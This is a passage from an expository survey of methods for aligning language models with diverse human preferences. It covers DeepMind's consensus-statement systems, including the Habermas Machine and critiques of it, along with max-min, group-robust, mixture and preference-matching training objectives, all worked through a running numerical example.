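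All this requires utilities to be comparable across people. Bakker and colleagues assume this "for simplicity", but their training data only partly support the assumption. The reward model learns only from pairs of drafts rated by the same person. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores would leave every such comparison unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which member of a group is worse off. The constant doesn't affect which draft the utilitarian rule picks, because it shifts every draft's mean by the same amount, but it can affect the max-min rule's pick by changing whose score is the lowest.

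Turning ratings into pairs also discards most of the information about how strongly people feel. Ratings of 7 and 2 produce the same training example as ratings of 7 and 5. At the extreme, the reward model would learn only each person's ranking, and might score everyone's first, second and third choices 1, 0 and −1. A would then have a mean of 0.2 and C a mean of 0, so the utilitarian rule would choose A. Noise in people's choices preserves some information about strength, as it does in pooled comparisons, because it reverses weak preferences more often than strong ones. Predicting each person separately recovers the compromise only if the pairs retain enough of this information.

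### What participants preferred

In the main evaluation, 530 people rated statements on familiar topics and 267 rated statements on new ones. The statements came from the full system, using the utilitarian rule, and from three versions of Chinchilla used for comparison. One was the fine-tuned drafting model without the selection step, so the group saw a single draft. The other two were prompted without fine-tuning, one with three worked examples and the other with none. Excluding ties, the full system's statements won higher average agreement than those of either prompted model in more than 70% of comparisons. They also did better when judged by the rating of each group's least satisfied member.

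In another test, each person rated three of the system's statements alongside the anonymous opinions of the other three members of their group. On familiar topics, people gave the statements a higher average rating than the opinions 78% of the time, and rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time. On new topics, the figures were 76% and 59.5%. The comparison favoured the system in one respect, since people had written their opinions to explain their own views and had no reason to seek the others' agreement.

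Agreement is harder to reach when members start on opposite sides of the question, which happened in about half of the rounds on familiar topics. In 40.8% of those divisive rounds, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Chinchilla with a bare prompt did so in 33.8% of them, and the fine-tuned model without selection in 31.9%. The full system thus succeeded seven to nine percentage points more often than the models that only read the opinions. Each model had two attempts per round, and a round counted as a success if either attempt succeeded.

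A round about smoking at home shows how predicting agreement can help. Three members opposed a ban and one wanted it. The full system proposed banning smoking in public places but not in the home. The three opponents agreed, two of them strongly, and the supporter of a ban somewhat disagreed. Without the selection step, the fine-tuned model proposed a ban only in homes with children, which reads like a compromise. One member agreed with it, two were neutral, and the supporter of a ban disagreed with it more than with the full system's proposal. This is only one case, but it shows that a statement midway between two positions may get less agreement from both sides than one closer to the majority's position.

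### What the individual predictions added

These comparisons mostly test the whole system, and only the selection step uses a separate prediction for each person. To measure that step, Bakker and colleagues compared the full system with a version that sent the fine-tuned model's single draft straight to the group. They fitted a regression to the agreement ratings, allowing for differences between participants and between questions. On familiar topics, selection had a coefficient of 0.12, and fine-tuning, measured against the prompt with examples, had a coefficient of 0.40. Selection therefore raised the odds of a higher rating by about 13%, and fine-tuning raised them by about 49%. The gap was smaller on new topics, where the coefficients were 0.26 for selection and 0.35 for fine-tuning.

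So selection helped, though less than fine-tuning did. Whether it helped because the predictions were individual is harder to establish. Almost any sensible score would weed out the clumsy drafts among the 16, and a pooled reward could do that too. One could settle the question by training a reward model on the same ratings without showing it anyone's opinion, then using it to choose from the same 16 drafts. Bakker and colleagues didn't show participants any statements chosen this way.

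The closest comparison with a pooled reward is in the appendix, where Bakker et al. compare the reward model with six simple scoring rules. Five of the rules measure how many words a draft shares with a person's opinion, and the sixth ignores opinions and always picks the longest draft. The reward model predicted people's choices better than all six, but the researchers ran this comparison on ratings they had already collected, and length is a far weaker baseline than a trained pooled reward would be. The study therefore does not show how much individual prediction improves on training with a single reward. Part of the gain may have been general, since the selected statements also received more ratings of "excellent quality", and Bakker and colleagues accept that these statements may simply have been more sensible or better written.

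They do have good evidence that the statements fit the particular group. For some statements, they silently left one or two of the five members' opinions out of the prompt. The excluded members rated their agreement with those statements 0.47 points lower than the included members did (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Quality ratings differed by only 0.10 points, which could be chance. If the system wrote statements that anyone would like, both sets of members should have agreed with them equally. But the drafting model also receives the opinions, so this effect could appear even without a reward model.

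Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the choice of welfare function mattered by having the system select statements under the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and max-min rules. They found no reliable difference in the average or lowest rating. In the only comparison where the difference exceeded chance, statements chosen for the highest mean served the least satisfied member better than statements chosen to help that member.

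Their explanation is that the utilitarian rule was already lifting the lowest ratings, so the three rules tended to favour the same outcomes. The same happens with the true utilities of A, B and C, for which every rule in the family picks C. Other causes could produce the same null result. Sixteen drafts from one model, written from one set of opinions, may seldom include both a statement that the majority loves and a different one that everyone can accept. The max-min rule also depends on a single prediction, the lowest, so one mistake can decide the outcome, whereas errors partly cancel in a mean. As explained above, the training data also don't determine whose score is lowest. The rules could still give quite different results in larger or more hostile groups. In the groups tested, stating the welfare function openly made the system's aims clearer but didn't visibly change what people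 got.

### The Habermas Machine

Much of the same team developed this design into the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A fine-tuned Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters again writes 16 drafts, and a reward model, now with only 1.4 billion parameters, again predicts each person's reaction from that person's opinion. The researchers changed how the system combines the predictions and gave participants a chance to respond.

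The Habermas Machine turns each person's predicted scores into a ranking and holds a simulated election by the Schulze method, instead of averaging the scores. This method elects any draft that beats every other draft in head-to-head majority votes. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares the strengths of chains of victories. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, a problem similar to the way duplicates distort Borda scores. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give two reasons why the team abandoned welfare functions. Adding up utilities assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, which they regard as questionable, and participants might gain influence by exaggerating.

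The change has a drawback in the running example. A wins both its majority contests, so the Schulze method puts A first, as training on majority labels does. Rankings leave less room for exaggeration because they omit how strongly people feel, but that information favoured C.

Participants then rank several winning drafts themselves, and each writes a private critique of the top one. The system uses the critiques to write new drafts, and the group votes again. In the example, the four people who get nothing from A could explain why, and one of the new drafts might suit them better. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. People might favour a revision just because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people who all wrote critiques. Statements that drew on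 the critiques still ranked above statements from a version of the system that was not given them.

The comparison with human writers was also tougher than in 2022. In each of 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member was trained as a mediator and promised a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators weren't professionals, and neither they nor the machine received critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

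Deliberation also moved people's own positions. Tessler and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the shares of a group on either side of a question before and after the discussions, and found that it widened by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Positions did not shift in this way in 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. The effect may not depend on AI, since convergence was similar in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

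Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election did most to produce statements that groups endorsed. In 2022 fine-tuning had mattered more than selection, so this is a notable change in favour of individual prediction. But the result reflects the predictions and the vote-counting together, so by itself it doesn't show how well a pooled reward would have chosen from the same drafts. The small reward model also did better than a prompted version of the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which suggests that ratings collected for the purpose helped more than general ability. That comparison dates from 2024 and may not hold for current models.

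The team repeated the procedure with 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK, in a virtual citizens' assembly of three weekly sessions. Most of the other participants had come from an online recruitment platform. Endorsement was about as high as before, and groups again moved closer together. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and there was some evidence that opinion moved the same way across groups on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The repetition covers a broader public, but it was run by the original team and in only one country.

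People may also decline to take part in such a process, however good its statements are. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany assessed possible uses of AI in deliberation. They were less willing to join discussions with AI facilitation, and those already sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. The participants never saw any statements from an AI mediator, so the study measures attitudes to the idea more than its performance. Their reluctance still matters for representation, because the system can't predict the agreement of people who stay away.

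*Habermolt* (2026) takes individual prediction further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that AI has made the mediator faster, while participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Using representatives makes a wrong prediction more harmful. In the Habermas Machine, a mistaken reward model may discard a draft that someone would have liked, but that person can still object to the winning draft. A representative that misunderstands the person it represents may make the objection badly or not at all.

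### Whether a consensus statement hides dissent

The most serious criticism of these systems is about their aim. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, accepts the statistics in the 2024 paper but denies that the procedure is deliberation (*Computation and Deliberation*, Communications of the ACM). Participants never talk to one another. They deal privately with a machine that searches for words they will endorse, and in his view this bypasses the disagreements through which people come to understand one another's values. He points out that the experiments didn't measure whether participants' attitudes towards each other changed, so the machine may have found wording they could endorse without resolving their conflict. He also worries that people who think of an AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

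*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus, so the machine departs from the theory behind its name. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and aggregation method reflects a view of what deliberation is for. This second criticism applies to every method in this field, including the pooled reward, but the DeepMind systems at least make their aggregation rule explicit, so critics can examine and dispute it.

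The published examples give this worry some support. The 2022 paper includes a round on whether the government should subsidise house prices, which the researchers picked at random from the divisive questions. One member had rejected subsidies outright, but the consensus statement opens with the claim that "we" believe in them, then repeats another member's opinion almost word for word. A reader who saw only the statement would not know that anyone disagreed. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous and use it to justify actions that the group never supported.

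Tessler and colleagues reply first with data and then with an argument about what agreement means. They placed every opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", using a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques. On this measure, the machine doesn't ignore minorities, and after the critiques it gives their opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group.

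But a position on a line can't show whether a reader would notice the dissent, because a statement that sets out both sides could land on the same point as a vague one that commits to neither. People's views also drifted towards the majority overall, which is less reassuring than the weights. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that people moved because they had seen more statements on the majority's side, which counts against a simple bias in the machine.

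The other reply is that people can endorse a statement without sharing every view in it. They may accept it as the fair result of a fair process, which Tessler and colleagues (2024) call "settled disagreement". The 2026 paper adds that a statement of common ground can record both what the group agrees on and what it disagrees on, which would then set the agenda for a vote or negotiation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise observes that a developer could prompt the machine to point out where people differ.

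This shows that the design could display dissent, but the experiments give little evidence about how people understood what they endorsed. Participants rated how much they personally agreed with the statement, so we can't tell from a high rating whether someone accepted it only as a fair outcome. In surveys, they said they usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, but an outsider couldn't tell from these answers how divided the group still was.

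On balance, the critics are right about the consensus statements, but predicting each person's agreement is still a useful method and doesn't require statements of that kind. A system that rewards predicted agreement will mention a disagreement only if doing so raises that prediction, and when a text begins with "we believe", readers can't tell who doesn't. The system already collects every member's rating, so the organisers could print the split beneath the statement. They could also ask for drafts that describe the remaining dispute and use the same reward model to check whether each side would recognise its own view in the description.

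Larger groups would make the problem worse. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that seeking endorsement from very many people could lead to short, bland statements. Their experiments used groups of at most five. For a thousand residents, they suggest a hundred tables of ten. The machine would first find common ground at each table, then combine the tables' statements ten at a time. They present this as more transparent because people can inspect the statements at every level. But it could also filter out a scattered minority. If one person at each table holds a view that the other nine reject, that person can be outvoted every time, and the view might not appear in any table's statement despite having a hundred supporters. A critique round at each table might prevent this, but the proposal is untested.

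Some researchers don't try to produce a single statement. *Habermolt* mentions Pol.is, a platform that has people vote on one another's comments and maps the clusters of opinion, and work by Fish and colleagues on choosing several statements that represent opinions in proportion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, uses AI only before the discussion, with a chatbot that helps each person think through an issue without steering them. In the experiment, 1,173 people in the United States talked directly to one another in 391 small groups. On a standard index of discussion quality, groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had no time to reflect and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected unaided. The benefit was largest where members disagreed, and participants reported more empathy with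 those who dissented, an outcome of the kind Sætra found missing from the Habermas Machine studies. Revel measured the quality of the discussion, while the Habermas Machine studies measured endorsement of a shared text, so the results can't show which design serves a divided group better.

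## Training for the worst-off group

The consensus systems need each person's written opinion before they can choose an answer. That suits a group of five settling a question, but a developer who releases one model to the public usually knows nothing about the person using it. One option is to train a single policy for everybody and judge it by the group it satisfies least. This applies the max-min rule during training, whereas Bakker and colleagues applied it to finished drafts.

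Suppose the developer in the running example knows both camps' utilities and applies no KL penalty. Always giving C yields a utility of 0.7 for the six and 0.6 for the four. The four are worse off, so the developer can raise the minimum by sometimes giving B, their favourite. If the policy gives C with probability q and B otherwise, the six get 0.7q and the four get 0.6q + (1 − q). The minimum is highest when these are equal, at q = 1/1.1. The best policy therefore gives C about 91% of the time and B about 9%, and each camp gets 0.64. It never gives A, although A has a higher mean utility than B. The calculation does not use the sizes of the camps.

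A KL penalty spreads the answers out. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, the max-min policy gives C 68% of the time, B 19% and A 13%, worth 0.60 to each camp. The single-reward policy at β = 0.1 is worth 0.98 to the six and 0.04 to the four. Both policies have a mean utility of about 0.60, so in this case the four gain a great deal at almost no cost to the average. (The same β doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two cases, because pooled rewards and utilities are on different scales.)

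### The theorem against a single reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with what they call an impossibility result. They assume a population made up of a finite number of groups, and write η(u) for group u's share of it. They measure the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance between their preferences. For a single pair of answers, this is the difference between how often each group picks the first one. Group u's alignment gap is the amount by which a policy trained for that group alone would beat the pooled policy, measured by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The theorem puts a floor under it:

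gap ≥ [λ_ψ / (64 β² L_π)] · ε(1 − η(u)) / D²

Here ε is how much further group u is from some group j than any other group is. D is an upper limit on the size of the features the reward model uses to compute scores, λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L_π is another constant from the proof. The lower bound rises as group u becomes more unusual or makes up less of the population.

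The theorem is more reliable about the direction of the effect than about its size. Its proof assumes that rewards are linear in bounded features, that data are unlimited, and that the pooled reward reproduces the average vote exactly. The last assumption fails in the running example, where rewards that predict 60:40 for A over C and for C over B must predict about 69:31 for A over B, but the real vote is 60:40. The proof sketch also squares the distance between the pooled reward and the group's own reward, so ε and 1 − η(u) should be squared too, but neither is squared in the stated bound.

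"Impossibility" is also a strong word for this, because any single policy leaves at least one group with a gap when groups want different things. Even the max-min policy gives each camp only 0.64, when the camp's favourite answer would give it 1. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that learning separate rewards doesn't remove the conflict, because one model still has to serve everyone. They choose the max-min rule for ethical reasons, citing the egalitarian principle that a society should do as much as it can for its worst-off members.

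### Inferring groups and training for them

Developers rarely know which group an annotator belongs to, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from annotators' choices. They use expectation–maximisation, a standard procedure for sorting data into hidden clusters. The developer picks the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives their recorded choices the highest probability, refits each model on its assigned annotators' choices, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

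This works only if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same annotator. Suppose one reward model assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of an annotator's choices and another assigns 0.4. After one comparison, the odds in favour of the first model are only 3 to 2. After ten, they are about 58 to 1.

With a reward r_u for each group, the policy then maximises

min_u E[r_u(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

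At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that reward. In the running example, a policy that always gave C would first move towards B, because the four are worse off. Once the six became worse off, the updates would move the policy back towards C, so it would hover around the balance point.

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues defined both groups by rule. The majority, which made up 80% of the data, always preferred the review that a classifier rated as more positive, and the minority always preferred the shorter one. Single-reward training produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Compromise was easy here because neither group cared about the other's criterion,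 so one review could fully satisfy both.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, using written descriptions of what each group likes. The experiment covered three pairs of groups, and each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, the clustering had placed every user in the right group.

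They also trained single reward models on different mixes of users from one pair of groups. With equal numbers, the model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority. The minority figure is worse than guessing, so training on this reward would tend to move the policy away from what the minority wants.

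Finally, they trained policies and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won. Group A is the majority in the ten-to-one mixes.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, even mix | Single reward, 10:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, group A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
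| Pair 1, group B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Pair 2, group A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Pair 2, group B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Pair 3, group A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Pair 3, group B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

Compared with the ten-to-one mix, MaxMin-RLHF improves the minority's result by about 12 points on average without lowering the majority's. But the researchers appear to have inferred their groups from an even mix of users, so the even-mix column is the fairer comparison, and there the average gain is about four points for group B and one for group A. Each win rate is based on 50 prompts and has a sampling error of about seven points, so no single row would establish a difference, though it is encouraging that MaxMin-RLHF is ahead in all six. The experiments also don't show how well the clustering would work when one group is rare. Neither group contains real people, so the experiments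 test whether the method can serve two known, consistent preferences, and the preferences of real groups are less clear-cut.

### Weighting groups by their loss

Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO, without separate reward models. They assume the developer already knows which group each comparison came from. For a policy π, each group g has its own DPO loss L_g(π), which measures how badly the policy's implicit reward predicts that group's choices. Training minimises the largest of these losses by giving more weight to groups whose loss is high. The method shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm with a different purpose. That algorithm's "groups" are batches of answers to one prompt, which it scores relative to one another.

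A high loss can mean that the policy neglects a group, but it can also mean that the group's choices are hard to predict. If a group's members pick the first answer 60% of the time, more or less at random, no model can get its average loss on that group below 0.673, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. A second group with a unanimous preference could then have a loss of up to 0.673 without becoming the worst group, and at that loss the policy gives the group's preferred answer a predicted win rate of just 51%. Minimising the worst loss may therefore do nothing for the second group.

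Losses also carry little information about how strongly people feel. In the running example, the six and the four contradict each other on all three pairs. If both camps judge every pair equally often, any departure from equal implicit rewards raises the loss of at least one camp. The policy that minimises the higher of the two camps' losses is therefore the reference model, which gives each answer a third of the time. That policy is worth 0.53 to the four, far more than pooling gave them, but the method doesn't find the compromise.

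Ramesh and colleagues recognise that protecting the worst group can harm the average, and propose a mixed objective:

(1 − χ) · Σ μ_g L_g(π) + χ · max_g L_g(π)

The weights μ_g set how much each group counts in the average, and χ sets how much additional weight the worst-off group gets. At χ = 0 this is ordinary weighted DPO, and at χ = 1 only the highest group loss matters. A value in between would also help with the erratic group above, because the unanimous group's loss still counts in the average.

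### Mixing models that already exist

MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and then a delicate round of reinforcement learning. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, show that a developer who already has one policy per group can skip the second part. For fixed weights λ_k that sum to one, the best policy for the weighted sum of the groups' rewards is the reference model multiplied by exp(Σ λ_k r_k/β). Each group's own policy π_k is proportional to the reference model multiplied by exp(r_k/β), so the same result follows from multiplying the policies together:

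π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^λ₁ · π₂(y|x)^λ₂ · … · π_K(y|x)^λ_K

Multiplying policies favours answers that no policy makes very unlikely. At β = 0.1, a policy trained for the six gives A 95% of the time and C 5%, and one trained for the four gives B 98% of the time and C 2%. Each gives the other group's favourite less than once in 20,000 attempts. Multiplying the two policies with equal weights produces C 69% of the time, compared with about 3% when choosing between them at random.

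To find the max-min weights, MPO samples prompts, draws several answers to each from the reference model, and estimates the constant that would make the mixture's probabilities sum to one. It then adjusts the weights to lower the average logarithm of this constant, and repeats. In the running example, the policy for the six gets about 48% of the weight, and the mixture is almost the same as the max-min policy at β = 0.1.

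MPO also deals with a problem that MaxMin-RLHF leaves open. A reward's zero point is arbitrary, so the lowest of several separately trained rewards may be lowest only because of where its zero was set. Wang and colleagues point out that if one reward is below all the others for every answer, it largely determines the policy. They therefore subtract β log E[exp(r_k/β)] from each group's reward r_k, where E is the average over the reference model's answers. That quantity is the best score group k could reach on its own KL-penalised objective. After the subtraction, the group's score on that objective is the negative of its alignment gap, so MPO in effect minimises the largest of the gaps in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem.

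Wang and colleagues tested MPO with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on positive sentiment and brevity, and with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three qualities of a helpful assistant. They report that it matched or outperformed MaxMin-RLHF while using much less computation. But one reader might want all the qualities tested in the same answer, so the tests show that the shortcut works but provide little evidence about how it handles people who want opposite things.

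### Why one comparison per person isn't enough

All these methods require information about how preferences divide the population, which the usual dataset can't provide. Suppose two populations judge answers by length and formality. In the first, half the people love long answers, half dislike them equally strongly, and nobody cares about formality. In the second, people are divided in the same way over formality, and nobody cares about length. Every comparison splits 50:50 in both populations. An egalitarian developer should keep length moderate for the first population and formality moderate for the second, but can't tell them apart from datasets with one comparison per person, however large the datasets are.

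*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) both prove the negative result with examples of this kind, in which half the population has the exact opposite preferences to the other half. The first paper assumes noisy Bradley–Terry choices, and the second assumes error-free ones.

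A second comparison from the same person distinguishes the two populations. If each person sees two pairs of answers, with the answers in each pair differing only in length, each person in the first population picks the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times. In the second, people choose arbitrarily, and half of them switch. A second comparison also separates the two groups in the running example that look the same when their choices are pooled. If each annotator compares A with B and A with C, 60% of the firmly divided group pick A both times. In the uniformly hesitant group, where everyone picks A six times in ten, only 36% do.

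Ge and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general theorem. They represent each person by a vector θ of the same length, and a person's utility for an answer is the inner product of θ with the answer's features. They also assume that the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction of the feature space. Under these assumptions, two comparisons per person, recorded as coming from the same person, determine the whole distribution of preferences and therefore the best answer under any welfare function. One comparison per person is also enough if people report whether their preference is strong, for nearly every threshold of "strong". Chidambaram and colleagues give a third solution, drawn from econometrics. Under mild conditions, it is enough for each person to choose a favourite from three answers instead of two.

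Ge and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a single comparison per person is enough to maximise mean utility. This is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal mean utilities, because Ge and colleagues make extra assumptions. The comparisons a person would answer "yes" to point, on average, along that person's own θ. Because every θ is assumed to have the same length, averaging over people gives the average θ. The equal-length assumption rules out the possibility that some people care more than others, which was the difficulty in the earlier proof.

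These results describe what could be learned from unlimited data. Learning the full distribution from two comparisons per person takes many more people than learning its average, and real annotators compare whatever answers a model produces. Two comparisons also can't resolve every ambiguity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers how votes can also split because a forced choice hides some people's real view, such as that the two answers are equal.

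### Whose preferences to collect

Developers who can't afford to ask everyone about everything have to decide whom to ask. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the concern for the worst-off to this decision. In their set-up, a language model reads a person's profile and guesses which of two answers that person would prefer. These guesses cost less than asking people, but are more accurate for some people than for others. The developer can replace a limited number of guesses with people's actual choices.

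A person's utility here is the accuracy of their training labels. It equals one minus the average squared error, with no error on comparisons that the person has answered. The method combines these utilities with a welfare function from the same family that Bakker and colleagues used, and always buys the label that would raise welfare most. The value of a label is roughly

(expected error removed) × (the person's weight) × (utility + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

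At ρ = 1, how much an improvement counts depends only on its size and the fixed weight. At ρ = −5, the same improvement counts about 2.7 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.6 as for someone at 0.8. The developer can use the fixed weights to favour a particular group, such as the intended users of a product. People's real labels are not available in advance, so the method estimates the errors by comparing the model's guesses with those of three other language models.

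Ding and colleagues collected true labels for 20% of the comparisons and gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the people. Label accuracy improved for the whole population, for the least accurately represented 10% and for the double-weighted group. They then used DPO to train policies on four collections of simulated people. With ρ = −5, the policies closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training only on the AI's guesses and training only on true labels. These policies predicted preferences better than policies trained on randomly chosen labels, including for people not in the training data.

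That recovery figure is an average, so the worst-served people may have gained more or less than that. Ding and colleagues report that using the purchased labels to correct bias in the remaining guesses improved results for the worst-served and left the mean about the same. The policy results come from synthetic people and measure how well the model predicts their choices, so they don't show whether real people would like the answers better.

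### Who counts as a group, and for how much

The max-min rule protects groups, so its effect depends on how the developer defines them. Suppose the six valued C at only 0.5, and the developer divided the ten annotators by age, with three of the six and two of the four in each half. Both halves would have a mean utility of 0.60 for A, 0.54 for C and 0.40 for B. The max-min policy would always give A, and four people would get nothing, although neither group would appear neglected. Inferring groups from people's choices avoids this mistake, and Chidambaram and colleagues argue that developers can't list in advance all the cultural, political and geographical factors that shape preferences. They replace the hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF with probabilities, so an annotator can count partly towards several groups. Someone still has to choose the number of groups, and people can't easily object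 to being placed in a cluster that has no name.

A group that is hard to please can also control the outcome. Suppose two people join the original ten, and each gets 0.3 from A and 0.2 from either B or C. They hardly care which answer they receive, but they are always the worst off or close to it. The max-min policy without a KL penalty now gives A 73% of the time, B 27% and C never. The newcomers' utility rises from 0.20 to 0.27, while that of the four falls from 0.64 to 0.27. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by minimising the largest regret, the difference between what a group gets and what its own best policy would give it. The newcomers' regret can never exceed 0.1, so they have no influence, and the policy returns to C and B. Minimising regret still doesn't settle how to compare strength of feeling between groups, because doubling all of one group's rewards doubles its regret.

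Max-min training can also give up a lot of average utility for a very small group. With 996 people in the first camp and four in the second, the max-min policy still gives C 91% of the time and B 9%. Its mean utility is 0.64, whereas always giving A would achieve 0.996. The small group's reward is also estimated from the least data, so training may depend most on the least reliable estimate. Defenders can reply that single-reward training would ignore the four completely, and that a developer can compromise between the two approaches. If we apply Ramesh and colleagues' compromise to utilities instead of losses, the best policy always gives A when χ is below about 0.33, always gives C when χ is between about 0.33 and 0.63, and uses the mixture of C and B above that.

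Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reject the egalitarian aim. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, they argue that a single policy serves a divided population best when it maximises the average of the different types' rewards, and that the main obstacle is missing information about annotators. The original example of ten annotators supports their view. C has the highest mean utility and gives the four 0.60, only slightly less than the max-min policy does, so better data would repair most of the harm under either rule. But if the six value C at 0.5, the mean favours A and the four get nothing, however good the data are. The max-min policy would then choose C 91% of the time and A 9%, giving everyone an expected utility of 0.55 and lowering the mean from 0.60 to 0.55. Whether helping the four justifies that loss is a moral question that collecting more comparisons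 can't settle.

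## Matching the range of opinion in the population

The utilitarian and max-min rules disagree about who should bear the cost of a compromise, but both look for the best answer or mix of answers. Another view is that where opinions differ, a model shouldn't look for a winner. Each answer should come up as often as people hold the opinion behind it. Wu and Bodhwani write the target as

P_M(y|x,g) ≈ P_H(y|x,g)

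Here g is a reference population, such as the adults of one country. P_H is the share of its members who give answer y to question x, and P_M is how often the model gives that answer.

In the running example, a policy that matches first choices gives A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. The four get an expected utility of 0.4, ten times what they got from single-reward training at β = 0.1, and the six get 0.6. But always giving the compromise, C, would be worth 0.6 to the four and 0.7 to the six, so all ten would be better off. Welfare therefore can't justify matching shares, at least in this example.

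The main argument for matching the range of opinion is that it represents the population accurately. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether its customers split 90:10 or 20:80, and a model that always gives the majority's choice doesn't show how large the majority is. Another argument is stability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two answers that are almost tied. If the policy always gives the more popular one, a tiny change in opinion can switch its answer completely, while a proportional policy would barely change.

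### Changing the penalty

The smallest change to standard training is the one Xiao and colleagues call preference matching. They keep the pooled reward but replace the KL penalty, so that the best policy becomes

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′))

with the sum taken over all possible answers. For two answers this is the Bradley–Terry vote share, so a 60:40 vote gives a 60:40 policy.

To find the right penalty, suppose the developer maximises E[r(x,y) + R(π(y|x))] for some unknown function R. At the optimum, with λ again the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one, every answer must satisfy

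r(y) + R(π) + π·R′(π) + λ = 0

If the policy matches the target, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of π·R(π), so integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants have no effect. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of answers, whatever the policy. That leaves −log π, whose average is the policy's entropy. The ordinary KL penalty at β = 1 contributes −log π + log π_ref, and the extra log π_ref is what pulls the policy towards the reference model's habits. That pull cut A to 14% in the earlier example with a 60:40 vote for A and a reference model favouring B. Preference matching gives A 60% of the time whatever the reference model favours. (Developers also use entropy bonuses of adjustable size to make answers more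 varied, but here the weight has to be exactly one.)

When Xiao and colleagues applied this directly, OPT-1.3B stopped producing natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is under the model, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. They suspect the cause is the number of possible strings. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense, the reward model hasn't learned to score nonsense, and an entropy bonus encourages the policy to spread probability over it. Their conditional version applies the new term only to text whose probability under the reference model meets a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. They prove that the policy still matches the reward model among whole answers that meet the threshold. But they tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, and hardly any full-length answer is that probable. Thresholds that high make sense only for single tokens, and the proof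 doesn't carry over directly to those.

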